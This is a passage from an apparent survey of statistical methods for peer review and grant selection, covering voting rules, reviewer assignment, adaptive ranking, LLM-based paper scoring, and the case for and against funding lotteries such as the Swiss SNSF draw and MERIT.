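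In tests on real data, the surprisingly popular method recovered the true order significantly better than Copeland's method, even with few votes. If the mixture described people's errors completely, Copeland's method would also find the true order with enough votes. So Copeland's worse results could be due to too few votes, or to widely shared misconceptions, which the mixture leaves out.

A reviewer's competence also varies from paper to paper. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore let the error in a review depend on how well the reviewer's expertise matches the paper. Conference software estimates this match on a scale from 0 to 1, and often assigns reviewers to maximize the total.

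Stelmakh and colleagues simulate a conference where software assigns reviewers to maximise the total match, which treats unconventional papers badly. Strong reviewers have a match of 0.9 with conventional papers and 0.5 with unconventional ones, while weak reviewers have matches of 0.5 and 0.15. Giving the conventional paper to the strong reviewer and the unconventional one to the weak reviewer yields a total of 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05. The opposite assignment yields 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The software therefore gives the unconventional papers to the reviewers who understand them least.

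Their own algorithm prioritizes the paper with the worst-matched reviewers. In the simulation, it gives the unconventional papers the best reviewers available and lowers the total match across the conference only from 300 to 296. The Condorcet model cannot represent this problem because it gives every reviewer the same chance of judging any pair of papers correctly.

### Errors of the wrong shape

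A maximum likelihood estimate is the best explanation of the votes only under the noise model used to compute it. Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015), in *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, call this a major shortcoming and cite Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) on the difficulty of identifying the right model. The exact shape of the errors made little difference in the tests on dots and sliding puzzles, where a rule fitted to people's actual errors did only slightly better than counting approvals.

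Procaccia, Shah and Zick avoid the question by assuming no distribution of errors, only that the votes are at an average Kendall tau distance of at most t from the true order. The best guarantee a rule can then give is a ranking within 2t of the true order. Any two rankings that are each within an average of t of the votes are within 2t of each other, because the distance between them is at most the sum of their distances to any one vote. The true order is one such ranking, and the Kemeny ranking is another, because no ranking has a smaller average distance from the votes. The Kemeny ranking is therefore always within 2t of the true order, and it can be found without knowing t.

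In many cases no rule can guarantee a better result. If half the voters submit the true order and half swap its top two candidates, the votes' average distance from the true order is 1/2. Nobody can tell from the votes which half is right, and adding more votes split the same way would not change that.

The guarantee is strong for accurate voters but useless for typical reviewers. If reviewers get a quarter of all pairs wrong, it allows the combined ranking to get half of them wrong, which is what a random order would do on average. Estimates from NeurIPS suggest that a reviewer gets about 32% of pairs wrong, so the case for combining reviewers' votes depends on an assumption about their errors, such as that they partly cancel out.

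A cautious rule can still do well in practice. Procaccia, Shah and Zick's preferred rule lists every ranking whose average distance from the votes is at most t, then picks the ranking whose greatest distance from any on the list is smallest. It beat many established rules on Mao and colleagues' data about dots and puzzles, as long as the assumed t was somewhat too high rather than too low.

*Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* assumes that most votes come from a Mallows model but that an opponent has replaced some votes after seeing all the others. Its estimator tolerates any share of false votes below 10%. The error, measured by how far candidates move from their true places, does not grow with the number of candidates.

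The paper motivates this by pointing out that a single outlying vote can badly distort a maximum likelihood estimate. The danger is limited for Kemeny's rule, because replacing one vote changes the margin on each pair by at most two. If the majorities form a ranking and every margin is larger than two, the result stays the same. With plenty of votes, simple majorities can also withstand many false ones. At p = 0.6, they remain correct on every pair until the false votes exceed one sixth of the total.

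The new estimator is useful when honest voters are so noisy that even a few false votes could reverse a majority. But its guarantee requires a number of votes on the order of (n/ε)², where n is the number of papers and ε is the share of false votes. For 100 papers and 5% false votes, that is at least four million complete rankings, more than any conference could collect. The result is still important because it shows what is possible in principle.

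### Checking the answer against more opinion

Researchers can test voting rules on dot counts, populations and film earnings because the correct answers are known. These tests show how people err when a true ranking exists, but not whether academic papers have one. For papers, researchers usually use the average opinion of other reviewers in place of a known answer.

Huang and Zhou (2026) illustrate the difficulty in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*. They tested several ways of using AI models to score papers, treating the average human score as the truth. Their main sample was 232 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, spread evenly over most of the range of scores. The best method was simply to ask GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate each title and abstract from 1 to 10. Its ratings correlated with the human averages at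 0.42.

The same method's correlation was only 0.20 on all 11,513 scored submissions. It was lower because most real submissions have similar scores, which makes them harder to rank than a sample with many very good and very bad papers. For comparison, a single human reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.45 with the average of the other reviewers' scores.

Huang and Zhou also estimated how noisy their standard was. Across the conference, the average of about four reviews had a reliability of 0.66, so about two-thirds of the variance in these averages reflected differences that reviewers agreed on. Even a perfect judge of those differences would therefore have a correlation of only √0.66, or about 0.81, with the average score.

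This correction accounts for private errors but not shared ones. In the earlier example, quality has a variance of 1, the shared error 0.5 and the private error 2.5. With four reviews per paper, an AI system that perfectly imitated the reviewers' common taste, including their bias toward polished writing, would have a correlation of 0.84 with the average score. A system that perfectly judged each paper's quality would reach only 0.69, so the test would rank it below the imitator.

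Citations offer a partial outside check. Human scores predicted them better than any of the AI methods did. But scores from one method, which asked the model to score papers in groups of five, still correlated somewhat with citations after Huang and Zhou controlled for the human scores. Those scores may reflect something that reviewers missed, or they may reflect fashionable topics, which attract citations whatever the quality of the work.

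### Which results survive

If reviewers differ in their values, the methods for combining votes can still be used, but their results mean something different. The Kemeny ranking is still the median of the reviewers' lists, and the average score still estimates the score that the whole pool of reviewers would give. A simulated recall of 80% then means finding 80% of the papers that the pool prefers. Claiming that a large group converges on the best work also requires assuming that the pool's preferences track merit.

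Shared errors are the most serious departure from the model, because they limit accuracy however many reviews are collected, and measurements of agreement do not detect them. They weaken the argument for collecting more reviews but have less effect on comparisons between procedures. A shared error in effect replaces the true order with the order that everyone perceives, and a procedure that recovers the perceived order better will usually select more of the truly good papers too.

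Unequal competence and errors that don't follow a Mallows model do little harm to pairwise majorities. The proof that majorities find the true order requires only that votes are independent and that each voter is more likely than not, by some fixed margin, to order each pair correctly. The close match between Borda's method and the most accurate rules is less secure, since it can fail when some papers are harder to judge than others. Exact probabilities, such as the one-in-six chance that A, B, C, D is the true order of the four papers, are the most fragile because they depend on every assumption of the model, including the value of p.

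Impartiality survives all of these departures. PeerNomination would still be impartial if papers had no order of merit at all.

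## Deciding between candidates near the cut-off

Noise matters most for candidates near the cut-off. Even if reviewers make no mistakes, small random bundles give papers just above and just below the cut-off nearly equal chances of a place, while much better papers are almost certain to get one. Grant panels show a similar pattern. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites Graves and colleagues, who resampled the scores of 2,705 Australian applications to imitate a change of reviewers. Of the 620 funded applications, 59% lost their funding in some of the resamples. Only 9% of all 2,705 applications were funded every time.

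An organiser can collect more judgements on the undecided candidates, or accept that the judgements do not separate them and draw lots.

### The cost of separating close candidates

Suppose the error in one review has 2.45 times the variance of paper quality, as estimated from NeurIPS. A conference then needs about 8 reviews of each paper to rank two papers correctly with 90% probability if their quality differs by one standard deviation. If it differs by a tenth of a standard deviation, the conference needs about 800 reviews of each. Eight reviews for every paper would still improve the selection, but much of the effort would go to papers whose acceptance or rejection was already clear.

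Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, direct the effort to the unclear cases. They rank papers by the probability of beating a randomly chosen rival, which is the Borda score on a scale from 0 to 1. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Compare each undecided paper with a randomly chosen other paper, and update the share of comparisons it has won.
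2. Put a margin of error around each share. The margin shrinks as comparisons accumulate.
3. Accept any paper that is clearly above the first one outside the cut-off, reject any that is clearly below the last one inside it, and continue with the rest.

Write τᵢ for the winning probability of the i-th best paper. If every paper gets the same number of comparisons, finding the top k takes a total of about

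n log n / (τₖ − τₖ₊₁)²,

because the two papers on either side of the cut-off determine how many comparisons everyone gets. The adaptive algorithm compares each paper only until it is clear which side of the cut-off it belongs on. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total is the sum of 1/(τᵢ − τₖ₊₁)² over the top k papers plus the sum of 1/(τₖ − τᵢ)² over the others.

With 100 papers, 25 places and evenly spaced values of τ, the adaptive algorithm needs about one thirtieth as many comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. It saves few comparisons if the top 25 papers are all equally good and the other 75 all equally bad, since every paper is then equally hard to place.

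In the evenly spaced example, about 60% of the adaptive comparisons go to the 25th and 26th papers. Confusing those two would do little harm, so a sensible organiser would end the comparisons earlier than the algorithm does.

The guarantee holds even without the Mallows model, as long as comparisons are independent and each pair has a fixed probability of going either way. Practical results are mixed. *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020) cites a crowdsourcing test in which an adaptive method performed nearly as well as a non-adaptive one while using 3% as many comparisons. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) found almost no difference in accuracy between active ranking and counting wins. But that test measured the average error over all the scores, and an adaptive method saves comparisons by leaving the scores of clear cases imprecise.

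### Reviewing in rounds

A fully adaptive procedure needs the latest results before it can choose the next comparisons. A conference sends out thousands of papers at once and waits weeks for the reviews, so it has time for only a few rounds.

Cohen-Addad, Mallmann-Trenn and Mathieu (2018), in *Instance-Optimality in the Noisy Value-and Comparison-Model*, study how the number of rounds affects the number of reviews. In their model, as in Condorcet's, every judgement has the same chance of being wrong. Finding the top k of n papers with a probability of at least two-thirds takes on the order of n log k judgements. For a fixed small number of places, such as 20, each extra round roughly replaces the number of judgements per paper with its logarithm. With 10,000 papers, taking logarithms to base 2 gives about 13 for one round, 3.7 for two and 1.9 for three. These figures suggest that the second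 round brings most of the saving, though they omit constant factors and so are not actual numbers of reviews.

The task is easier if near misses are acceptable. If any k papers from, say, the true top 1.1k will do, the number of judgements needed per paper does not grow with the number of papers, as long as the judgements can be spread over a few rounds.

AAAI reviewed papers in two rounds in 2021, as *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022) describes. Every paper first went to two reviewers. If both recommended rejection with enough confidence, the conference rejected the paper and sent its authors the reviews, with no chance to reply. The remaining papers got at least two more reviewers. Because the rule could reject papers early but not accept them, even papers that clearly deserved acceptance got the extra reviews.

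Under the noise model, such a rule should lose few good papers. At the NeurIPS noise level, a paper at the 90th percentile has a 21% chance of a below-average score from one reviewer, but only a 4% chance of below-average scores from two. The 4% figure assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If both reviewers always made the same error, the risk would stay at 21%.

A second round also makes more work for the organisers, who have to chase reviewers twice. They must hold back some reviewers at the start, because the timetable is too tight to recruit more once the undecided papers are known, as *Near-Optimal Reviewer Splitting in Two-Phase Paper Reviewing and Conference Experiment Design* (2021) points out. ICML introduced two phases in 2009 and dropped them in 2011, apparently because the manual process had become hard to manage. It brought them back in 2022, following AAAI's design.

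In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026) propose avoiding the second round by predicting which papers will be borderline. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compare 1,000 ICLR submissions in pairs, and took the 30% it placed nearest the cut-off. Of these, 41% were also among the 30% nearest the cut-off in the conference's own results, compared with the 30% expected from a random choice.

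For a conference with 30,000 submissions and 9,000 spare reviews, they estimate a gain of about 24 better decisions over assigning those reviews at random. By the same formula, even perfect prediction would gain only about 150. They also count any changed decision as an improvement, although an extra noisy review can make a right decision wrong.

### The Swiss lottery

The Swiss National Science Foundation began drawing lots for some fellowships in 2019. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, developed a statistical method for deciding which proposals enter the draw. It assumes that

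score = overall mean + proposal's quality + assessor's leniency + random error.

A strict assessor has negative leniency. If one assessor usually scores half a point below the others, a 4 from that person means about the same as a 4.5 from an average assessor. Correcting for leniency matters when assessors score different proposals. If everyone scores everything, a strict assessor lowers all the averages equally. Heyard and colleagues also let an assessor's leniency vary between proposals, but that variation can't be separated from random error when an assessor gives each proposal a single score.

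The model uses the scores to estimate the probability that one proposal is better than another. A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival is at least as good. Suppose A is better than B with probability 0.9 and better than C with probability 0.95, while B is better than C with probability 0.6. The expected ranks are then 1.15 for A, 2.3 for B and 2.55 for C, so A is clearly first and B and C are almost level.

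The foundation draws a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. It then gives each proposal an interval that contains its true rank with 50% probability. Proposals whose intervals cross the line can go into a lottery. Heyard and colleagues applied the method to five fellowship panels from February 2020, and three of them needed no lottery. The medical panel could fund seven of the 14 proposals it discussed. With this method, five were funded outright, five were rejected and four went into a lottery for the last two places.

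Heyard and colleagues call the 50% interval a political choice, made to keep lotteries small. It leaves a quarter of the probability on each side, so the method can fund a proposal outright even when there is almost a one-in-four chance that its true rank is below the cut-off.

They also simulated ten assessors scoring 50 proposals with a known true order. The average squared error in a proposal's rank was 3.7 with the model and 4.3 with simple averages. This supports the model's ranking, but the simulation did not include the lottery.

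### The case against drawing lots

A funder who trusts such a model has no reason to draw lots. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove this for any measure of success. A lottery picks one of several possible selections, so its expected value is a weighted average of their expected values and cannot exceed the highest of them.

Suppose two proposals compete for the last place, and the probabilities that they belong in the top k are 0.55 and 0.50. Choosing the first gives a 55% chance of being right, and tossing a coin gives 52.5%. The difference is small, but a coin toss never gives a better chance than choosing the more probable proposal. This argument holds even if the reviewers are inaccurate, as long as their scores carry some information.

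The noise model also weakens the complaint that a sharp cut-off treats nearly equal papers very differently. Before the reviews come in, random errors in reviewing already give such papers on either side of the cut-off nearly equal chances of acceptance, and a lottery adds a second source of luck.

Wang tested whether scores below the cut-off carry information, using 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year, choosing them by mean score would have selected papers that ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in later citations, on average, than papers drawn by lot. With 1% more papers, the advantage would have been 10.7 points.

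Citations are an imperfect measure of merit, and Wang could trace them for only about 70% of the papers. The lottery in the comparison also covered all the rejected papers, whereas funders usually draw lots among close cases, where choosing at random sacrifices less merit. Wang also cites a natural experiment in which extra US government money paid for 165 heart, lung and blood research grants below the usual funding line. Their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 grants above the line.

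Another way to rescue borderline work is a golden ticket, which lets one reviewer save a proposal that the others would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used a version since 2017. Wang imitated it by choosing rejected papers that had one score unusually high relative to their mean, and these did no better than papers chosen by lottery. The noise model predicts this, because an isolated high score is mostly error. But real reviewers might use their tickets for reasons their scores don't show.

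### Preparing for the worst case

Goldberg and colleagues defend lotteries for funders who do not trust any probability model. Their method, MERIT, takes as input the number of places and an interval for each proposal's quality. The interval might run from the lowest score to the highest, or cover the mean scores obtained by leaving out one reviewer at a time. A proposal counts as better than another if its interval lies entirely above the other's, but if the intervals overlap, either proposal could be better.

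MERIT sets each proposal's chance of selection to maximise the expected number of true top-k proposals selected under the least favourable ranking that fits the intervals. Suppose four proposals, A, B, C and D, have overlapping intervals and compete for two places. A funder who picks A and B gets neither of the best two if C and D are better. If each proposal has a 50% chance of selection, the funder gets one of the best two on average, whatever the true ranking.

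Finding the best probabilities is a linear program with a constraint for each possible ranking, and there are far too many rankings to list. The algorithm starts with a few constraints, solves the program, adds constraints for rankings under which the solution falls short, and repeats until no such rankings remain. A final step shifts probability from clearly worse proposals to clearly better ones, so that no proposal can win while a clearly better one loses. The more common design, a lottery among all proposals above a quality threshold, does not prevent this. MERIT processed more than 11,000 papers in less than five minutes on a laptop.

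In simulations based on the Swiss model, MERIT, the Swiss lottery and simply taking the model's highest estimates all found about the same number of the true top proposals. Choosing by mean score did much worse. But the variance in the simulated reviewers' leniency was four times the variance in their random error. In Cortes and Lawrence's fit to real NeurIPS scores, leniency varied less than a fifth as much as the other disagreement, so correcting for leniency would gain less there.

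With intervals from real review data, MERIT's worst-case share of the top proposals was up to 19 percentage points higher than the Swiss lottery's. MERIT optimises for this worst-case share, which is based on the least favourable possible ranking and does not measure how often either method would be right.

Under both methods, a larger budget can also lower a proposal's chance of funding. In the Swiss data, some proposals' chances under the Swiss method fell from 75% to 52% when the number of places rose from 89 to 90. This can happen when the extra place moves the funding line and brings more proposals into the draw.

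### Limiting the effect of one review

A lottery with sharp boundaries can also magnify small differences in scores. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, simulated lotteries to choose oral presentations from accepted ICLR and NeurIPS papers. Under both MERIT and the Swiss method, changing one review by one point could shift a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

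They call a lottery L-smooth if changing the reviews by a total of δ changes the selection probabilities by at most Lδ in total, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Their Clipped Linear Lottery achieves this by setting each probability to

w × mean score + b,

with negative results raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. The number b makes the probabilities add up to the number of places. The slope w is Lr/2 for r reviews per paper, so a smoother lottery has a flatter slope. The table shows an example with four papers, two places and w = 2.

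| Mean score | Chance of selection | Chance if the third paper's mean rises to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

Under this rule, adding places never reduces any paper's chance of selection. However, the selected papers have a lower average score than the highest-scoring papers would. The difference is at most (1 − k/n)/(4w), which is 0.094 when w = 2 and a quarter of the papers are selected. No equally smooth rule can guarantee a difference below 0.070. The resulting loss in true quality depends on how informative the scores are.

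### Reasons that the noise model leaves out

The argument for MERIT assumes that the funder cares about the worst case and cannot say how likely it is. The noise model assigns a probability to each ranking, so it gives no reason to focus on the worst one. Even if the model is slightly wrong, choosing the proposals with the highest estimates still beats a lottery, as long as proposals with higher estimates are better on average. A lottery helps if proposals with higher estimates might be worse on average near the cut-off, for example because reviewers share a dislike of unusual work. The Condorcet model rules out such shared errors.

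Funders often say that lotteries save time because panels no longer argue over small differences. The noise model leaves out the time spent on discussion, so it cannot be used to assess this benefit. But a panel could save the same time by stopping the discussion and funding the highest scores. A lottery saves more time only if panels find it easier to leave a close decision to chance than to a difference of a tenth of a point.

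A lottery can also show what funding achieves. If chance alone decides which of several similar applicants get a grant, a funder can later compare winners with losers and attribute systematic differences to the money. The noise model covers a single round of selection and doesn't include the value of what a funder learns for the next round.

When candidates' estimates are exactly equal, drawing lots is as good as any other way of choosing between them, even under the noise model. Such ties can be common, as in the simulation of ICLR's 2027 rules. A correction for strict and lenient reviewers might separate some of the tied papers, so under the model the conference would do better to apply it before drawing lots.
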